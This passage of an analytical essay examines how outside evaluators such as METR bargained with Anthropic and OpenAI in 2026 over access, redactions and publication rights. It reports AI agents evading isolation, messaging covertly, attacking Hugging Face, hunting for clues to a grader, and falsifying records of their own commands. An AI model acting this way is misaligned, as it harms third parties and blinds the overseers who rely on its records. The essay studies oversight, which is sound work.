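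Waiting therefore probably did Anthropic little harm. Evaluators lost pre-release testing time that they cannot recover. Irregular may also have lost fees, although it works for several developers. The evaluator's stall payoff would fall to 0 and its share to 3, as in the earlier example of a developer that can release without the report.

Anthropic also paused training for several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. This gave evaluators no extra leverage, because Anthropic would have taken the loss whether or not they accepted its conditions. If the pause set Anthropic back 2 units, the total value of cooperating would fall from 10 to 8, and the developer's stall payoff would fall from 4 to 2. That would still leave 6 units to divide, so the evaluator would still get 3. No evaluator has publicly contested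 the conditions, but one that wanted to would have been in this weak position.

### Telling a safety stop from avoided scrutiny

Concern for safety and fear of embarrassment are hard to separate because the same event can cause both. If a model behaves dangerously during a test, the developer has a good reason to stop the test and may also prefer that nobody repeat the finding.

Anthropic's actions in July mostly fit the safety explanation. It stopped its in-house cyber tests and some of its training, which a company that only wanted to keep outsiders away would have had no reason to do. It also disclosed the incidents itself, and Irregular later confirmed the underlying problem.

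During the halt, the public had to rely largely on Anthropic's account. Irregular waited to publish its own until all the customers involved had made public statements. Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developer intends). By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. It said its earlier analysis had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs and had been limited by its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. A developer's first reason for a suspension may therefore be wrong even if it is sincere.

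Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR could use this access to check Anthropic's account of what the models did. To rule out that Anthropic suspended testing to avoid scrutiny, METR would also have to examine the decision to suspend, including which outside tests were under way and what they had found by then. Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention examining that decision.

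Events after the halt are harder to interpret. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give AISI the model before its launch, although comparable US organisations had access. According to the newspaper, this was the first major model released without AISI being able to test it beforehand. TNW had not verified the report, and Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision.

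*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that AISI had reported the unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 only weeks earlier. Anthropic might have worried about AISI's ability to contain its tests or disliked the findings. The reason could also be unrelated to the incident. Ticong notes that only selected US organisations can currently use Mythos 5.1, and some UK officials suspect that American companies are becoming protectionist. The British government says that AISI continues to work with Anthropic, so this may have been a single refusal. But if Anthropic resumed testing with other evaluators and left AISI out, AISI would be in much the same position as if the halt had continued.

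OpenAI had also paused some model work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The British government says that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The testing may not have overlapped with the pause, but it suggests that a developer can slow its own work and still let a government evaluator test its next release.

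Outsiders could judge a suspension more easily if the developer published a list of the evaluations it stopped, the dates its own equivalent tests stopped and restarted, and the date each evaluator regained access. Anthropic has published its conditions for restarting but few of these details. It had a good reason to withhold most of the transcripts at first, which was to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered, but that reason does not apply to the dates when evaluators could resume work.

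Developers could also report which planned outside tests did not happen before a release, and why. The public still cannot tell whether Irregular lacked access to Mythos 5.1, ran out of time or never planned to test it.

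## METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how an automated scorer would grade their work. Three people from METR and Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two days there, but the work took six days over three visits, and they received a nearly complete set of records only on the last visit. Anthropic had suspended outside cyber testing a few days before the investigation began, but nobody suspended the investigation itself, and the evaluators gained more access as they continued.

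### What the two sides agreed

Most public information about the investigation comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. It gives the evaluators' side of the negotiation, and OpenAI had the right to redact it.

On 28 July, the day before the two sides reached an agreement, METR published its request that outsiders be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. According to The Decoder, METR also suggested removing parts of that data in more thorough investigations to see how the model's behaviour changed.

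The agreement was much narrower. It covered seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and how they reasoned about it. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators would not look at how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope.

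OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It later said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the investigation started a week before that talk, so the investigators may have accepted the dates without knowing how much of the agents' activity fell outside them.

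### How two days became six

The investigators relied mainly on transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used. Their report includes a dated history of what they requested and received.

| Date | What the investigators had or asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July (first visit) | Began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, and asked for more | Added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries |
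| 1–2 August | Submitted a draft saying they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were | Gave feedback and invited them back |
| 3 August | Proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps | Chose to go ahead without it, saying it would take substantial time to assemble |
| 5–6 August (second visit) | Analysed the data they already had and asked staff how OpenAI had selected it | Answered questions and gave them more computing capacity |
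| 7–12 August | Submitted a new draft saying that their transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity | Repeated their check on a larger sample, put the share at about 30 percent and invited them back |
| 13–14 August | Listed what they would need to verify that a larger set was complete | Agreed to provide most of it |
| 15–16 August (third visit) | Worked with about 1,300 transcripts in total | Shared about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had |

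The 7 August draft relied on a fairly simple check of 100 messages chosen at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and in only three of those cases did the investigators' transcripts include the agent that had written the message. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six. During the third visit, the investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They estimated that they now had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

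With the extra data, the investigators learned on their third visit that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent had run another. At least 96 transcripts contained clear signs of this, although all the examples the investigators saw were small tests. An earlier search for deception had missed it. At the end of the second visit, the investigators had also been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. If the investigation had stopped then, the public would have had a much weaker account of the incident, and possibly no warning that agents could tamper with the evidence investigators rely on.

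### What the investigators could not do

The investigators could not send questions to the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not run it again under different conditions to find out why.

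The investigators also had no direct access to data in OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask OpenAI's staff to assemble each dataset. Parts of the account therefore depend on OpenAI's word. For example, OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts and that no critical steps were missing from the days between 26 June and 6 July. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had only one transcript from that earlier period.

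The investigators also had too much material to read themselves. Three people had six days to analyze over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. They warned that it made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them without their noticing. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. METR took no payment, but it could not have done the analysis this quickly without computing that OpenAI could withdraw.

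Charnock and colleagues describe the investigation as limited by both access and capacity. A stronger contract might have given the investigators direct access to OpenAI's data, but it would not have given them time to read all of it.

### Redactions and edits

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. For cases where they failed to agree, the investigators used a statement at the top of the report to tell readers whether they believed anything important was missing without a label. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

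The redactions are labelled, but they still limit what readers can check. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed various quantities and some context about how the main model had been trained and used. For example, the investigators calculate that technical resets erased 7.5 percent of the agents' activity, but say the true figure is probably lower and estimate 3 to 4 percent. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower estimate, so readers have to take it on trust.

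A developer might well want to keep competitors from learning how it trained an unreleased model, but the same information would help outsiders judge whether its other models are likely to behave the same way. Reuters cites a person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies who said this kind of overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

The investigators submitted six versions of their report between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI replied four times with feedback, redactions or edits. The investigators say they made corrections in response and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes probably made it more accurate, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better. But without the earlier drafts, readers cannot tell which changes corrected mistakes and which softened the findings. The investigators did not get to see OpenAI's own report on the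 incident before both came out on 26 August, although OpenAI had drawn on their work for it.

### The fear of discouraging other developers

In a footnote, the investigators write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and wants them to keep sharing information about serious incidents voluntarily. They write that they were "consciously aware" that their work might lead developers not to invite outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. Evaluators rarely discuss this pressure in public.

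This pressure did not depend on OpenAI threatening anyone. Any developer can refuse to let investigators in, and other developers would see how OpenAI fared after agreeing. A harsh report might therefore lead them to refuse METR access. METR's independent funding doesn't remove the pressure, because donors can't give METR access to a developer's records.

The investigators add that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. This is compatible with the admission, since they could have kept every important fact and still chosen a gentler word, moved a criticism further down or accepted a redaction they might otherwise have opposed. Such choices matter in a report of more than 80 pages because most readers will see only the beginning or a news summary.

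Parts of the report also suggest that the pressure did not change it much. It opens with the number of agents involved, their attack on another company and their efforts to falsify records, none of which is flattering to OpenAI. It has a long section on the limits on the investigation. The investigators also disclosed the pressure, which they could have left out.

The investigators' praise for OpenAI calls for a little more caution. They call OpenAI forthcoming and the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigations. Much of this praise rests on specific facts, including the thousand or so transcripts, the extra computing capacity and the nine researchers who answered their questions in some depth. But the investigators also wanted other developers to follow OpenAI's example, which gave them a reason to describe it generously. The access they finally received was good for answering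 the seven questions, but it did not extend to the questions OpenAI had excluded, so the praise should not be read as covering those.

### Why OpenAI gave more access

The investigators' drafts may have worked as an implied threat to publicize the gaps in the data. Both invitations to return came after a draft that described missing or uncertain data. The second draft could have embarrassed OpenAI, because publishing it would have revealed that OpenAI had shown the investigators only a minority of what happened.

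The exchange on 3 August is evidence against this explanation. The investigators offered OpenAI a choice between providing more data and having them publish a report that described the gaps, and OpenAI chose the report. It changed course only after the second draft. Perhaps the threat had become stronger, because a report based on 30 percent of the activity sounds much worse than one by investigators who are unsure how much they saw. Or perhaps OpenAI had not realised how much was missing until it repeated the check. It is unclear whether OpenAI could have used its redaction right to remove the 30 percent figure. If it had, the investigators would presumably have had to warn readers in the statement at the top.

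OpenAI also had its own reasons to want a credible report. It planned to publish its account of an attack by its own agents on the same day, and outsiders had little reason to trust that account. This would explain why it spent time on a larger version of the investigators' check and then gave them a result that confirmed their criticism. But OpenAI planned only two days at first and kept its safeguards out of scope, although an independent opinion on them would have been particularly useful. Those choices make more sense if OpenAI wanted a credible answer to a limited set of questions.

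Ordinary cooperation also explains a good deal. OpenAI was still doing its own investigation of the incident, and its understanding changed during August. It supplied about 200 more transcripts and the full message board during the first visit, before the investigators had submitted any draft. It also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million, and gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had been blocking their analysis. OpenAI and METR already knew each other, since METR had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

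OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was far less complete than the final set, even though its search terms included the single string used to find the final set, the address of the agents' message board. This fits less well with simple helpfulness. The investigators do not report a reason for the difference. A commenter on LessWrong, under a post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wondered whether OpenAI was mostly trying to protect research secrets about the main model. This might explain caution at the start, but there is no direct evidence for it.

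The dates best fit an explanation in which OpenAI was willing to cooperate, needed a credible report, and learned from the drafts what the report still lacked. Only the correspondence between the two sides, or an account from the people at OpenAI who approved the visits, could show whether fear of the published gaps was decisive, and neither is public. The public record does show that the investigators asked repeatedly and backed their second complaint with a number, and that OpenAI checked the number and then provided most of what they wanted.

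There is no sign that the investigators threatened to leave, and leaving would have been a poor threat. If they had stopped on 3 August, OpenAI could still have given its conference talk and published its own report. The investigators would have lost their most important data, and they might not have been free to publish what they had already found. They gave up much less by describing the gaps, which made the report as it stood less valuable to OpenAI but left them able to improve it.

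### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

About five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. Keach Hagey, Maxwell Zeff and Berber Jin broke the story in The Wall Street Journal. Their article, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cites people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said in a statement on 1 October that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*).

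One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. In a post of 8 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI had told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any.

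Both men said OpenAI had given their contact with evaluators as the reason for their dismissals, but neither accepted this as the full explanation. Korbak believed that OpenAI had fired him for warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni called the dismissals pretextual.

The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

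OpenAI disputes that the firings were retaliation. In a 9 October note, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the three researchers had described and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once.

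The former employees dispute OpenAI's account in an open letter. In the passages quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they write that they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who passes on trade secrets, even to an evaluator it has invited in, but it could also use a vague confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic.

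The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation in either case. Because the investigators could not access OpenAI's data directly, they depended on employees to find records, explain systems and mention things nobody had thought to ask about. Employees who do not know what they are allowed to share may answer only the exact question they hear, and an evaluator would have difficulty noticing what they left out. The protection from retaliation that evaluators have asked developers for may not cover the developers' own staff. The letter urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules, even strict ones, would probably do less harm than uncertain ones.

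Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Apollo Research's agreement followed in November. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published another review, for which one employee from each spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents. Some or all of that work may have taken place before the dismissals, so the review is weak evidence about how OpenAI's staff have dealt with evaluators since.

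## How evaluators' terms at Anthropic changed from 2023 to October 2026

METR first tested an Anthropic model in 2023, under an agreement that gave it no right to publish its findings. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access close to that of its own risk staff, and that the company could not veto their findings. There is no public sign that METR threatened to leave in between, so something else probably explains most of the improvement.

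### The early pilots

METR described its early work on Claude as an informal pilot or a research collaboration. It was bound by the non-disclosure agreement and had too little access to do what it considered a proper evaluation. It wanted formal arrangements in which companies committed to giving access, but had none yet.

Anthropic could also manage without METR. METR's website lists no public evaluation of an Anthropic model between March 2023 and October 2024, when METR reported on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR may have done other work privately, but Anthropic kept releasing models during those 19 months.

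### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, contributes to a later catastrophe. The team received both the full text and the version Anthropic planned to publish, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the difference. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. This gave readers an outside opinion of the redactions, although they still could not see the redacted text.

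The formal terms still favoured Anthropic. Under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR writes that both sides informally understood the review as a check for leaks and that Anthropic changed nothing. But METR describes no procedure for disputes, and the informal understanding would probably not have helped METR much if Anthropic had disliked the conclusions.

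METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems, and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

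However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list. It planned to check them through private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training.

By March 2026 METR was assessing individual redactions. Anthropic had removed five passages from its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers accepted all five redactions but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic had attributed another redaction to "public safety reasons", and the reviewers wanted the label to mention the company's operational security.

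METR also published some things it had learned privately. Anthropic had told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than reported. METR wrote that this slightly increased its expectation of undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

Unlike with the OpenAI investigation, readers could also see how the review had changed. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended reading the review of the version it had originally received.

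In May METR was more critical. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey on how people used its model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was too small. Three months later Anthropic gave METR a large amount of internal data for a new assessment. The public criticism therefore did not end the relationship, although METR could not have known this when it published.

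### How a company could leave the Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR also tried a different arrangement with several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation very hard to stop.

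METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report, which they had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit some reports for approval.

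METR did, however, let each company withdraw silently, for any reason, at any point before the company approved the release of non-public information. Since the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently have read METR's findings about itself and then withdrawn.

METR does not say what it could have published after a company withdrew. The word "silently" suggests that it could not have disclosed that the company had taken part. METR would have had no approved information from the company, but it could presumably still have used public sources and tested public models. Readers also cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left.

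A developer could leave with almost no consequences, because METR had agreed in advance not to explain the departure publicly. METR's right to publish without the companies' approval therefore helped it only with companies that had decided to stay.

METR writes that its need for good relationships with companies influenced its decision to offer a silent exit. Four competitors were letting an outsider examine their internal use of AI in a process with no established template, and some might have refused without an easy way to leave. METR also objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

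METR probably had less leverage without comparisons between developers. A developer that looked worse than its rivals would have had a reason to improve, or to give METR evidence in its defence. But a company that expected to come last would have been the most likely to use the silent exit.

A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for this pilot, because METR could not have written the report without the companies, and any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing.

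### The talks of September and October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have editorial independence. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement between President Trump and leading AI executives. The accord lists independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but does not specify how evaluations should work.

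Anthropic's existing arrangements did not change at once. On 22 September METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. METR noted that it had written the first draft, that Anthropic had been able to review and edit it, and that METR had approved the result. The text came from Anthropic's system card, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to want some say in it. Still, a summary that the developer can edit falls short of the independence Amodei had described.

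Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October. The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell which side of the negotiations they were on.

Anthropic disputed part of this account. It told Reuters that the claim that it sought significant control over publications did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

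Both accounts could be true if Reuters' sources were describing talks with new evaluators, or if Anthropic changed its position with METR between 5 October and the day it answered Reuters' questions. Anthropic's answer confirms that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

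The companies were worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. METR already had rules that partly addressed this, which METR (2026) had described in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive material to small internal groups. But a developer relying on these rules has to trust METR to enforce them. One measure under discussion in October was to have developers' employees watch embedded teams as they worked. This might have prevented some leaks, but it would also have made it harder for staff to speak frankly to evaluators.

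On 14 October METR published its own proposal. According to Reuters, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would be difficult if a company observer had to be in the room. Timely publication matters because a developer that cannot block a report may still be able to delay it until after a release.

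METR also proposes three assessments on its website. The first would analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. The second would examine whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and the third would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Publishing these proposals made it easier for outsiders to see how much of what METR wanted to examine a developer later agreed to.

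### What Anthropic announced on 15 October

The next day Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

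Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information, or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

The restriction on architecture could matter for some of METR's work. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that the model did not do an unusually large amount of computation between the words it produced, since a model that did might reason without leaving a readable trace. An evaluator that cannot see the architecture would presumably still have to rely on the company's confirmation.

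Anthropic is developing three levels of access, which Reuters describes as follows.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What the evaluator needs for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None named |
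| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This lets METR object without giving up the rest of the assessment, as does Apollo's right to report that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

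Readers would still have to trust METR's judgement when it objected, since they could not see the disputed passage. METR accepted most of Anthropic's earlier redactions, which might make readers more likely to trust its objections, because they would give little weight to an evaluator that objected to everything.

Reuters' account of the terms does not cover how either side can end the arrangement, how much notice it must give, or whether METR could publish an unfinished assessment. A right to publish without approval is much less useful if the developer can remove the evaluator a week before the report is ready.

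A silent exit like the one in the Frontier Risk Report would be harder this time. Anthropic has publicly named METR, given the number of staff involved and said that METR will publish its results. If no results appeared, people would ask why. This publicity gives METR some protection even if the contract gives it none, although people still wouldn't learn from it what METR had found.

### What METR, SecureBio and Faculty could do without Anthropic

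METR does not need Anthropic's money, and its funding has grown quickly. In November 2025 it was seeking about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026, including a new programme of risk assessments with AI companies (METR, 2025). In August 2026 it announced funding commitments of around $71 million, far more than it had sought for any one of those areas.

METR's alternatives to access at Anthropic are much worse. Without that access, it can test only released models and cannot read internal incident records or interview staff. It could also spend more time on OpenAI or another developer, which would keep its employees busy, but the public would not learn what was happening at Anthropic.

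SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in a weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If SecureBio left in protest, Anthropic could presumably withhold approval, and the public would have no review.

Anthropic has also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to finish the review, and possibly a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous Risk Report, so Anthropic has some basis for trusting it. But if Anthropic refused to expand SecureBio's access and rights, it has not announced criteria that would let outsiders check whether the reason was a leak or an unwelcome finding.

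In September Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work would include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. In early October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical.

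Faculty is a commercial firm, and Anthropic presumably pays it. Accenture has many other clients, so losing this contract would probably not threaten its survival, and financially it could leave more easily than a small nonprofit that depended on evaluation fees. But a firm that sells services to companies also has a reason to avoid publicly quarreling with one. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and it lists financial independence as a requirement. How well Faculty meets that requirement depends on the fee and on any other business between the two companies.

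Anthropic seems to have given more weight to its history with each evaluator than to the evaluator's ability to survive without the contract when it set terms. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, is far larger than METR, yet Anthropic said that METR had broader access and publication rights than any of its other evaluator partners.

### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR published two reports about Anthropic on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work was separate from the embedded evaluations and began well before them. The reports are therefore a better guide to the older terms than to those of 15 October.

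The older terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

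Anthropic gave METR unusually good access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it shared more than METR had expected. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

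Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Its main calculation, based on a score that combines many tests, gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The team's final judgement also drew on evidence that readers could not see, and METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

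McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to speed up their research, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. This argument is stronger here than for most redactions, because evidence about why research is accelerating also shows how to accelerate it. But it could justify removing almost anything from a report on this subject, and outsiders cannot check how broadly Anthropic applied it.

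Anthropic did let METR publish some awkward details. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could have removed the private figures because they were non-public information.

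METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had reached the early warning threshold in the company's own policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then.

Under the October agreement, Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions. If it redacts most of the key evidence from the next assessment as well, the new wording will have made little difference. METR could say publicly that this had happened, which is an improvement, but readers still would not see the evidence.

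### Why the terms improved

More money probably helped METR do more work, and it may have made METR more patient in negotiations. But METR did not accept fees from developers even when it had much less money, so Anthropic never had a payment to withhold. A fundraising announcement in August also does not easily explain why Anthropic's position changed between 5 and 8 October.

METR's record explains more. By October 2026 it had handled Anthropic's confidential information through several reviews, and Anthropic distinguished between evaluators it had worked with and new ones. The simple bargaining model leaves out this effect of reputation. METR gained its reputation partly by making concessions, such as the silent exit and its restraint over redactions, but it also published the critical review in May during that time. An evaluator that had only pleased Anthropic would have been less useful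 to the company, because outsiders would have had no reason to believe its reports.

The public pledges also strengthened METR's position. Amodei had said evaluators should publish without editorial control, so losing METR over that issue would have embarrassed Anthropic. METR would not have needed to threaten anything, because Anthropic could foresee the press coverage if METR refused to sign. However, if Reuters' sources are right, Anthropic still sought strict control more than three weeks after the pledge.

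The effect of press attention is harder to assess. Reuters published its story in the same week as Anthropic's announcement, after the reported shift on 8 October, so publication cannot have caused that shift, though reporters may have asked questions earlier. The story could also have influenced the timing or wording of the announcement without changing the terms.

Anthropic also had reasons to want a credible evaluator. Amodei was asking the industry to slow down and accept outside checks, which would have seemed insincere if his own company had censored its evaluators. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. Investors might value an outside opinion on its risks, but they might also value its trade secrets, which would give Anthropic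 a reason to insist on redactions.

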